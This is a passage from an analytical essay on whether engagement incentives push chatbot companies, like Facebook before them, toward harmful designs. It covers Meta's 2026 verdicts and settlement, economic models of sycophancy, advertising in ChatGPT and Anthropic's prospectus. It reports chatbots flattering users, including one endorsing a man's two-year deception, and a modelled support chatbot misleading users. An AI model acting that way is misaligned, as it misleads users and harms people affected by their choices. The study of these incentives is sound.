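Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, which does not rule out that effect as one of the reasons. Guy Rosen, who oversaw integrity, denied that the company had shelved two other tools because they reduced use or upset conservatives. He said one had worked less well than hoped and the other could have punished publishers for their followers' comments.

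Leaked documents and unhappy employees are likely to overrepresent the arguments that the integrity teams lost. Facebook also made changes without internal opposition even though they reduced engagement. In the days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to reliable news publishers, though the company later said it had always meant this to be temporary.

### Safeguards that cost engagement only at first

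Some of the losses that worried Facebook may not have lasted. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from universities and companies, including seven large platforms. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Facebook's managers that ranking by predicted engagement works. When researchers gave some people feeds sorted mostly by date in 2020, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. But Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a platform can often raise retention further by giving weight to the quality of posts, even if this reduces clicks at first.

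In one test, Facebook randomly assigned a group of users to a feed with fewer of its quality safeguards, which included penalties for clickbait and for pages built mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

YouTube saw a similar pattern over a shorter period. Three weeks after it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5%. Within three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking.

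Platforms usually run launch tests for one or two weeks. If Facebook had judged its safeguards by a test that short, the results would probably have favored removing them. Chatbot companies face the same problem when they choose between models based on a short A/B test.

The two-year result does not show that safety changes always benefit the company in the long run. The penalties with the biggest effect were for clickbait and ad-filled pages, which people click on and then resent. Users can learn within weeks that a page's headlines are misleading. Some Reddit users similarly came to resent ChatGPT's flattery, but users who never notice the flattery don't have that reason to leave.

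The evidence also comes largely from people with a stake in the conclusion. YouTube's result is based on an executive's account of his own product, and the workshop participants who believed that quality raises retention worked for companies that would like this to be true. Much of their data is private. Cunningham and colleagues separate what participants believed from what public sources confirm. Only a few experiments in the public record ran for more than three months.

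Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and those who did not. Ranking changes can reduce specific bad experiences, such as unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but they seldom have a detectable effect on broad measures such as wellbeing. This is another reason for chatbot companies to measure specific harms directly rather than rely on general surveys.

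### The verdicts and settlement of 2026

Courts began to make Meta pay for its design choices in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users. The jury awarded the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million in total, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. Fortune (2026) reports that the same month, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

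In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the New Mexico case that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. He also told Meta to hide the number of likes on young users' posts and to stop sending them notifications at night and during school.

But he refused to order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplaying videos, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). He cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal.

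A larger case, which 29 states had filed against Meta in 2023, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. Florida stayed out of the settlement and plans to go to trial, and New Mexico keeps its own judgments.

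Meta (2026) puts the guaranteed payment at about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if certain conditions are met. The consent decree for the 29 states gives lower figures, $12.2 billion rising to $17.1 billion, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), because other states settled related claims separately. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Arab News.

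| | Guaranteed | If all conditions are met |
|---|---|---|
| Total over ten years | $12.7 billion | $18 billion |
| Average per year | $1.27 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Share of 2025 revenue, per year | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Days of 2025 revenue, per year | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The real burden is slightly lighter, because a payment due in 2035 costs less than one due now. At a 5% interest rate, ten equal payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today. Meta said it expected to record an expense of about $10 billion.

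The states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion, about eleven times the maximum Meta will pay. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day. Investors may have thought the new rules would have little effect on its business, or they may have feared a worse result.

The rules apply only to under-18s in the states and territories that took part. By default, these users can spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and cannot use either app between midnight and 6 a.m. They need a parent's permission to change either limit. Private messages are exempt from both. Meta must also mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, and prompt teenagers who have been scrolling for 15 minutes. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

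The settlement leaves the main source of engagement largely alone. Meta can keep its personalised recommendations, targeted advertising and main feed algorithms, Anadolu reports. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off automatic play, and their parents can require either. But few people change settings. According to a 2021 internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The time limit will probably affect far more teenagers than the unpersonalised feed, because the settlement makes only the time limit a default.

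Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the time limit to allowing a child only two hours of cigarettes a day. He also objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm.

Meta will pay the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. If they sign on, Meta's own limits will also tighten, to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the clause as a way to limit the competitive harm to Meta. Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If this is true, a company that acts alone loses those users without protecting them.

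Biedscheid had the same worry when he declined to order stricter age checks, partly because they would put Meta at a disadvantage. The argument is convenient for Meta, but it has some basis. When Character.AI closed its chats to teenagers, its chief executive also expected some of them to move to other chatbots. An industry-wide rule would remove this objection, and Meta is trying to get one through its settlement.

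### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A chatbot company has more room than Facebook to avoid the conflict between safety and engagement, because a chatbot writes its own replies while Facebook ranks posts that other people wrote. If the only posts about a dispute are furious, Facebook can only choose which of them to show, but a chatbot can write an answer that is both candid and kind.

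Facebook's engineers could find the weight that rewarded anger and set it to zero. A chatbot company can also change the weight on a reward signal, but it then has to retrain the model, and the OLMo experiments showed that the flattery may have come from something other than that signal.

The difference also matters in court because Section 230 covers what users post, and users don't write a chatbot's replies. Courts haven't settled how far they will accept that distinction, so a chatbot company can't count on the defence that helped Meta keep its algorithm in New Mexico.

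Advertising supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue when Zuckerberg turned down the wider reshare change, so every lost session meant a lost chance to show advertisements. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same for 20 minutes a month as for 20 hours, which weakens OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations. But OpenAI still has an incentive to make subscribers like ChatGPT enough to renew, and it now sells advertisements too.

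Each extra message also costs a chatbot company more, because every reply needs fresh computing, while showing someone one more post costs very little. Character.AI, for example, spent more on computing for its average user than it earned. A company in that position loses money on its heaviest free users and has a financial reason to limit them, which Facebook never had. Computing may get cheaper, which would make chatbot companies' incentives more like Facebook's.

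Long experiments are also harder to run on chatbots. Facebook could withhold some safeguards from a group of users for two years because the feed kept its basic form. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default model after 15 months and has released several models since, so a two-year comparison would require keeping an obsolete model running. A company could avoid this problem by giving the same random group the less flattering version of every new model.

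The legal response has been much faster for chatbots than for Facebook. Facebook opened in 2004, the Wall Street Journal published its internal research on teenagers in 2021, and states sued Meta in 2023. ChatGPT had been public for less than four years when the first states sued OpenAI. Prosecutors already have the argument that a product's design can harm children, and they can work from Meta's documents and settlement.

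Biedscheid had decided that he could not order changes to the algorithm that chooses what children in New Mexico see in their feeds. But he did order Meta to prevent those children from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

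## Does concern for reputation discourage flattery or reward it?

A chatbot company that wants to seem accurate may have a reason to flatter if nobody checks what its chatbot says. By contrast, Facebook benefited from penalizing clickbait because people soon learn which pages have misled them. An economic analysis of sycophancy, published on Bowdoin College's website, argues that flattery would fail in the same way, because a provider of information depends on its reputation and nobody would trust a professor who had falsified data. But other scholars can check a professor's data, while hardly anyone checks what a chatbot tells people about their own lives.

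### Why agreement looks like accuracy

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that concern for reputation can lead newspapers to tell readers what they already believe. In its model, readers want only the truth and publishers want a reputation for accuracy. Readers often can't verify a story, so they judge the newspaper partly by whether its stories fit their beliefs. This is sensible, because an unreliable source contradicts the truth more often than a reliable one. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or judgment. A publisher who expects that reaction may hold back the story even if the evidence for it is good.

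Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a colleague has been taking credit for her work, and she asks an adviser. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 60% of the time). She expects an excellent adviser to agree with her 70% of the time, because that is how likely she thinks she is to be right, and an ordinary one to agree 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Agreement therefore raises her confidence that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 56% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.54)), and disagreement lowers it to 39% (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.46)).

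If she later learns the truth, the advantage of agreeing with her disappears.

| What she learns afterwards | Her belief that the adviser is excellent, if it agreed | If it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 39% |
| The colleague did take credit | 63% | 0% |
| The colleague did not | 0% | 63% |

Now suppose an ordinary adviser has evidence that makes it 60% sure she is wrong. If the truth never comes out, agreeing with her earns a rating of 56% and candour earns 39%. If the truth is certain to come out, candour earns an average of 37.5% and agreement 25%. Candour therefore earns the higher average rating only if the chance of the truth coming out is above about 58%. If the adviser were 90% sure she was wrong, that threshold would be only about 25%. These figures assume that she takes the answer at face value and that the adviser benefits in proportion to her opinion of it.

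The woman in this example may learn to expect flattery, and then agreement will impress her less. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that where nobody can check, an ordinary source will slant its reports until agreeing and disagreeing do equally well for its reputation. Here, the adviser would reach that point by reversing about 35% of the findings that went against her, and she would get worse advice. They also prove that if excellent sources are rare and the slant persists, a publisher would benefit from being forced to report honestly. Their full model assumes that readers are less sure of themselves than this woman is, but the logic is the same. A chatbot company could have a similar reason to welcome a binding test for sycophancy.

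Training on raters' choices can make a chatbot flatter users without anyone at the company planning it. Users may not notice the flattery. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) reports that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and thought flattering and objective replies were equally neutral. One user in that study had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like a considered opinion, and he has no easy way to check whether it is a good one.

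### Where somebody checks the answer

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant where the truth comes out quickly. Weather forecasters are a good example, because when they forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports are a better test, because readers have strong loyalties and little at stake. New York Times editors' predictions of American football games from 1994 to 2000 did not favour the New York teams overall. Both examples are consistent with the theory, though journalists might also have professional reasons to be honest about sport.

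Code is the chatbot output that users can check most easily. If a chatbot tells a programmer that a faulty program is correct, the program may crash within a minute and show that the chatbot was wrong. Programmers also have little use for compliments. Noshin and colleagues quote a user exasperated that ChatGPT opened its answers to technical questions with praise such as "Beautiful". Business users check some answers too, because a colleague or customer may notice a wrong total in a report. But a program that runs can still be badly designed, and a business plan that a chatbot praised too highly might take two years to fail, for reasons unrelated to the advice.

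Personal advice is at the other extreme. A woman whose chatbot tells her that she was right to stop speaking to her brother may never learn whether an apology would have repaired the relationship. If the quarrel gets worse, she may take that as proof that the chatbot was right about him. The chatbot has heard only her side, so the company would find its answer hard to check even if it wanted to.

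There is evidence that models represent different types of sycophancy separately. A company that sells one model for both coding and personal advice may therefore find that the model's candour about code doesn't carry over to users' quarrels.

### Do rival chatbots expose flattery?

Gentzkow and Shapiro's other remedy is competition. If a newspaper slants a story, a rival may report the facts and embarrass it, and the more rivals there are, the more likely readers are to see a correction. This works only if the rivals are independent. If one owner controls all the newspapers and they share the same quality, they confirm each other's stories, and adding more does not reduce the slant.

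Competition between chatbots is a much weaker check. A rival company can't see the conversation, so it can't correct the answer unless the user takes the question to its chatbot. Some users do, but another app may run on the same model, and a different model may have the same bias. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

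Models differ, though, in how much they adjust their answers to match users' views. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's endorsement of a claim shifts with what the user seems to believe. In August 2026, the leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored +28 when answering questions, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored +16, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored +1, which was indistinguishable from zero. A second opinion is therefore much more useful from some chatbots than from others, but few users know which ones.

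Whether competition would reduce flattery also depends on why people choose flattering chatbots. If they mistake agreement for accuracy, a rival can win them over by exposing the mistake, but if they simply enjoy agreement, it can do so by flattering them more. Gentzkow and Shapiro contrast their theory with one by the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer, in which readers like confirmation and competition makes the news match their beliefs more closely.

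The experiments described earlier support both explanations, since people rated flattering answers as better and also liked feeling understood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So there is a market for candour, though probably a smaller one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence that competition will not make flattery steadily worse. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some of the decisions, they talked for a few minutes to a chatbot that used either an ordinary prompt or one telling it to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The ordinary version supported that choice in 62% of its arguments, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

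People found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. They were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, so they valued a better model more than extra flattery. Sycophancy across the 54 models had not risen significantly since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want.

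The experiment did not include a chatbot that was less flattering than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether a company would lose users by making its chatbot more candid. Many of the tasks had correct answers and cash bonuses, conditions in which Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect people to value accuracy most. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects when the subject is closer to people's identity or self-esteem.

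The most surprising result is that the ordinary chatbot made decisions less extreme, even though it favoured the user's side. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, probably because the chatbot also mentioned considerations they had neglected. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. At least for decisions like these, consulting a biased chatbot can be better than consulting none.

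### Can a judge reward the honest chatbot?

Companies also make models compete before users see them, by asking people to choose between two answers. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) analyse a contest in which one chatbot knows the truth and the other is guessing. A judge tries to pick the informed chatbot, and each chatbot gains only from being picked. The judge has a rough idea of the truth, which lets her rule out some answers.

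Suppose the truth is a number between −1 and 1, and the judge's own estimate can be off by up to 0.5. A blind guess of 0 has a 50% chance of being close enough to her estimate to seem possible, while a guess of 1 has only a 25% chance, so the guesser does better by staying near the middle. The informed chatbot also has a reason to tone down a true but extreme answer, unless the judge corrects for this.

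In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, she favours the more extreme of two answers whenever both seem possible. The informed chatbot then does best by telling the truth. If she tossed a coin instead, the incentive to pander would return.

This is a hopeful result for companies that train on comparisons, but it depends on a judge who rewards the less expected answer. The raters in Anthropic's preference data tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The result also requires one chatbot to be better informed than the other, and when both have heard only the same side of a quarrel, both are guessing. In some versions of the model, the less informed chatbot shifts its answers towards what the judge already thinks likely, while the better informed one stays truthful. If that is right, giving a chatbot better information should reduce its flattery as well as its errors.

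More choice does not guarantee better results for users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example, not about flattery, in which a strong new model becomes available to two competing platforms. Both adopt it, and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but it occurs because the second platform no longer offers anything different, which is also the weakness of asking two apps that run on one model.

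### When flattery becomes visible

Reputation did work against flattery in April 2025, when people posted GPT-4o's replies online and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Unlike private flattery, these replies were seen by people who weren't being flattered. Suppose a man is 70% sure of his idea for a soggy cereal cafe, and the chatbot tells him it is promising. His belief that the chatbot is excellent rises from 50% to 56%, as in the earlier example. A stranger who sees the screenshot and gives the cafe a 10% chance will lower their rating of the chatbot from 50% to 19%. If 1,000 users each received flattery like this in private, about 210 such strangers would cancel the gain in the chatbot's reputation.

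Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a newspaper whose readers are evenly split on a question will report honestly, because a slant that impresses one side puts off the other. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so it can agree with both sides of a dispute without either knowing. Public ridicule can still discourage flattery, but only if someone shares the answer and outsiders can see what is wrong with it. Most people can recognize an absurd reply, but few can judge whether a stranger should leave her husband, and she is unlikely to post the conversation.

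Private flattery may harm people who aren't the company's customers. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, argues that a flattering conversation also harms the people the user talks to afterwards. If a chatbot's flattery convinces a woman that she owes her brother no apology, he can't give the chatbot a bad rating, and he may not know that she consulted one. The argument extends the theoretical model by Chandra and colleagues, so it doesn't measure the harm.

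Users who notice flattery don't always penalise it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who detected it became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Eugene Torres, the accountant who cut ties with his family, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. Users can also blame the wrong version. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' data remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and complained that the versions after May were too agreeable, although OpenAI had withdrawn its most notorious update in April.

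Users' suspicion still helps in theory. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that gains when people engage with it and can mislead them about whether they need support. Suppose 30% of users need it, and people engage only when they think there is at least a 60% chance that they do. The chatbot then does best by telling everyone who needs support that they do, along with 29% of those who don't. If users required a 75% chance, it could mislead only 14% of those who don't need support. In the model, users lose nothing on average because they allow for the lies, which is a generous assumption about people looking for comfort.

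The flattery that people notice affects their decisions less than agreement does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning best predicted how the chatbot affected decisions, and flattering language was the worst predictor. They also report an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust, and Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced it. A company worried about ridicule therefore has good reason to remove the compliments, but less reason to stop its chatbot from taking the user's side.

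## Does the way a chatbot earns money decide the outcome?

Companies often earn money in different ways from people using the same model. A programmer's employer may pay for each request, while someone asking for advice about a family quarrel may pay a flat monthly fee, or pay nothing and see advertisements. Investors may subsidize both users while the company grows. Each source of money gives the company a reason to want a different kind of use.

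### What an extra message is worth

Suppose a user sends 100 more messages this month than last month, and each reply costs the company half a cent in computing. These figures are invented, but the price of a click on an advertisement, $5, comes from analysts at New Street Research, cited in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*.

| Source of money | Effect of 100 extra messages | The user who pays best |
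|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $20 a month | Loses 50 cents | Someone who writes little and never cancels |
| Advertising, with an ad on one message in five and a $5 click on one ad in 100 | Gains 50 cents | Someone close to buying something |
| Business customer paying 1 cent a reply | Gains 50 cents | Someone whose employer thinks the work is worth the bill |
| Investors who value weekly users | Loses 50 cents, and the user count stays the same | Someone who had stopped using the product and comes back |

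Extra messages can still be profitable under a flat subscription. If the habit behind those 100 messages raises the chance of renewal by more than 2.5 percentage points, the expected extra revenue from the next month's fee exceeds their cost. Companion apps that sell subscriptions depend on habits like this.

The gain from advertising is less certain. New Street has warned that $5 a click may be too high. Below $2.50, the extra messages in this example would lose money. OpenAI says that in most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or aim for a particular outcome. The company therefore earns little directly from someone who talks about loneliness for three hours and clicks on nothing.

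When business customers pay by use, a company has the most direct reason to want more use, because it earns more per task if its model writes needlessly long answers. But the customers see the bill and can compare it with the work done.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, a filing for investors, is public. OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). It now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. Until then, the public can't read the risks OpenAI has described to the regulator, and knows its finances only from the company's own statements and journalists' sources.

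| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.2 billion weekly users (company statement) | 5.4% of US internet users in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT (Emarketer forecast) |
| Paying customers | Almost 100 million people (company statement) | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in a year (prospectus) |
| Revenue | Run rate of $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) | $16.96 billion in the third quarter (amended prospectus) |
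| Operating loss in the third quarter | About $13.5 billion (Financial Times) | $567 million (amended prospectus) |
| Advertising | Run rate of $3 billion (company statement) | None |

Anthropic's quarterly results come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its customer numbers from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and the forecast from MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Auditors usually check only the annual accounts in a prospectus, so the quarterly figures are probably unaudited, but shareholders can sue if they are false. OpenAI's figures have no such legal backing. Its run rate also includes recent usage projected over a year, so it differs from the revenue OpenAI books. OpenAI told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue for 2026.

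It is unclear how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers. The company told the Financial Times that its total run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its business run rate doubled, so consumer revenue probably grew more slowly. If all 100 million paying users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, nearly half the November run rate. The actual figure depends on how many users have cheaper or more expensive plans.

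Claude has about a seventh of ChatGPT's expected reach in the United States, yet Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic earns more than OpenAI. Investors have responded by valuing Anthropic more highly. Its November share offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff, while OpenAI hoped for at least $1.4 trillion in its latest funding round and settled for $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's larger losses also explain its lower valuation, and its 1.2 billion weekly users did not make up for them. Brockman's decision to rank revenue above weekly users fits the investors' response. It weakens one reason to chase return visits but adds to the pressure to earn money from the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying.

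### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. They reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. Its annual run rate of $3 billion is 6% of the company's total, or about 23 cents a month for each non-paying user, roughly half of what Character.AI earned per user. But OpenAI plans to show advertisements more widely. New Street expects the number of commercial chats on ChatGPT to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, as the share of chats carrying advertisements rises from 20% to 28%. If commercial chats are the ones with advertisements,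 the larger share explains only a 1.4-fold increase, and the total number of chats would have to grow about sixfold to explain the rest.

ChatGPT's advertising system also gives OpenAI a reason to want users to describe their needs in detail. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers. Someone who has described their budget, kitchen and deadline is probably worth more to a kitchen company than someone who typed "ovens".

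Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, defended the company's advertising at an industry conference, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He argued that OpenAI wants far more people to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it, so it needs another way to fund their use. This is a good argument for some advertising, since the cheapest alternative is to limit free use, as Character.AI did.

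Shomair named five principles that OpenAI adopted before it tested any advertisements:

- advertising should serve the company's mission
- it should not influence answers
- conversations should stay private
- users should have choice and control
- user trust and experience should come before revenue

He said OpenAI had refused some requests from its advertising partners because of these principles. That is some evidence of restraint, though it comes from the executive responsible for the revenue.

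Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February over the introduction of advertisements. She argued that the company risked copying the social media model of optimising for engagement, according to The New Republic. Shomair's assurance that ChatGPT's answers "are separate from the ads" does not address this concern. Even if advertisers never influence a reply, OpenAI might come to prefer models that bring people back more often, because more chats give it more chances to show advertisements.

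Her argument is a prediction, and the public evidence doesn't show that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains or chooses its models. The company released the flattering GPT-4o update about ten months before it began showing advertisements, so it made that mistake without them. Advertising would add to an existing incentive.

Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. They could use accounts with and without advertisements to ask ChatGPT for product recommendations, then compare how often advertisers' products appear. They can't run a similar test of OpenAI's 2025 statement that it does not judge success by time spent, because the evidence is in its training rewards and launch decisions. A company could also stop judging success by time spent and still reward return visits, which OpenAI said it tracked.

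The advertising business has its own engagement metrics. In November, OpenAI began giving advertisers estimates of how many people saw their ads and how many times each person saw them on average, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*. Both numbers tend to rise when people use ChatGPT more, whether or not the staff who train the model pay attention to them.

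Advertisers can also push OpenAI towards safety. OpenAI announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it was developing new ways to understand "brand suitability", an industry term for whether a brand is willing to appear next to particular material. A supermarket would not want its advertisement beside a conversation about suicide, which gives OpenAI another reason to detect such conversations. Advertisers give it less reason to worry about flattery, because a chatbot that praises a user's bad idea doesn't embarrass the supermarket.

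### What it costs Anthropic to refuse advertisements

Anthropic has never sold an advertisement, and its prospectus contains no plan to start (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The company uses this as a selling point. During the Super Bowl in February, it ran commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbots, including one in which a therapist interrupts a man's questions about his mother to promote a dating site. Daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, AdExchanger reports, and its daily active users rose 11% after the game. The commercials probably caused much of that increase, although any Super Bowl campaign would bring in some new users.

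Refusing to run advertisements in Claude costs Anthropic very little. If Claude has a seventh of ChatGPT's audience and could earn as much from each user, advertisements would bring in about $440 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Its leaders may object to advertising on principle, but the refusal doesn't show whether they would still refuse if they had 1.2 billion users and a much smaller business selling to companies.

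Unlike both companies, Google already runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, so it can pay for a free chatbot with money it earns elsewhere. But ChatGPT now handles roughly a fifth as many search queries as Google, according to Digiday. Google therefore has a reason to keep people coming back to Gemini even if it earns nothing from their conversations.

### Does business revenue protect consumers?

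Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which pay for the amount of text its models process, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. It is reasonable to expect this to help individual users too. A bank that uses Claude to check contracts wants it to point out mistakes, and a company that trains its model to do so may produce a more candid chatbot for everyone. A company that earns most of its revenue from businesses also has less revenue at risk if a safeguard annoys individual subscribers.

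Claude's behaviour is consistent with this. Its Pander Score was the closest to zero of the three models compared earlier. The New Republic cites a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks and the only one that actively tried to dissuade the user.

Anthropic developed its test for sycophancy in 2022 and began commercial sales in 2023, so its business customers can't have caused its concern about sycophancy. They may have made that concern easier to keep, but looking at one company isn't enough to separate the effect of its revenue from the effect of its founders' views.

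A candid model for businesses also doesn't guarantee a candid chatbot for consumers. A company can use the same base model for both and give each version its own training, instructions and personality settings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, changing the prompt was enough to make a chatbot take the user's side more often. xAI likewise gave Ani, a companion that people chose for fun, instructions that would have been useless in an office chatbot.

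Some business customers of AI model suppliers sell to lonely people. Replika once ran on OpenAI's model, and Character.AI moved to models built by other companies. If a companion app like these pays its supplier by use, it pays more when its users talk for longer, so the supplier's business revenue depends on consumer engagement.

Anthropic's disclosures to investors show that selling mainly to businesses has not removed the risk to consumers. The company told investors that the effects of its products on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, it also warned that its models might influence people at risk of suicide or self-harm, and that children who get around its age limit of 18 may be more vulnerable to manipulation or overreliance. The terms of use that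 limit its liability might not prove "enforceable or adequate" if someone sued after a serious incident.

The prospectus is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. In it, Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic's promises to the public are stronger than its promises to shareholders.

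Anthropic has unusual protection against shareholders who might want more growth. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust can elect a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

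These arrangements limit what shareholders can demand, but Anthropic still has to pay for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It holds $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it has time. Its five largest customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers have no long-term contract. If a few of the largest left, Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to earn more from individual users.

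## Are lawsuits and laws costly enough to outweigh engagement revenue?

A company that wants more revenue from individual users has to weigh it against possible losses from lawsuits and regulation. Families and state governments filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, and several governments wrote rules for companion chatbots. The effect of these lawsuits and rules on a company's choices depends on how much they are likely to cost it, and how soon.

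### When legal costs outweigh the revenue

Legal costs deter a company from using an engaging design when:

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

G is what the design earns, L is what the company would have to pay because of it, and p is the chance of having to pay. The company would pay after t years and could earn a yearly return of r on the money in the meantime.

Turley's October 2025 goal of raising daily active users by 5% gives a rough way to estimate G for OpenAI. The estimate needs several assumptions, none of which OpenAI has confirmed:

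- Consumers bring in $24 billion a year, the earlier estimate, which is just under half of OpenAI's reported run rate.
- Consumer revenue rises in step with daily users.
- The engaging design produces the whole 5% increase and lasts for a year.
- The extra users cost nothing to serve.
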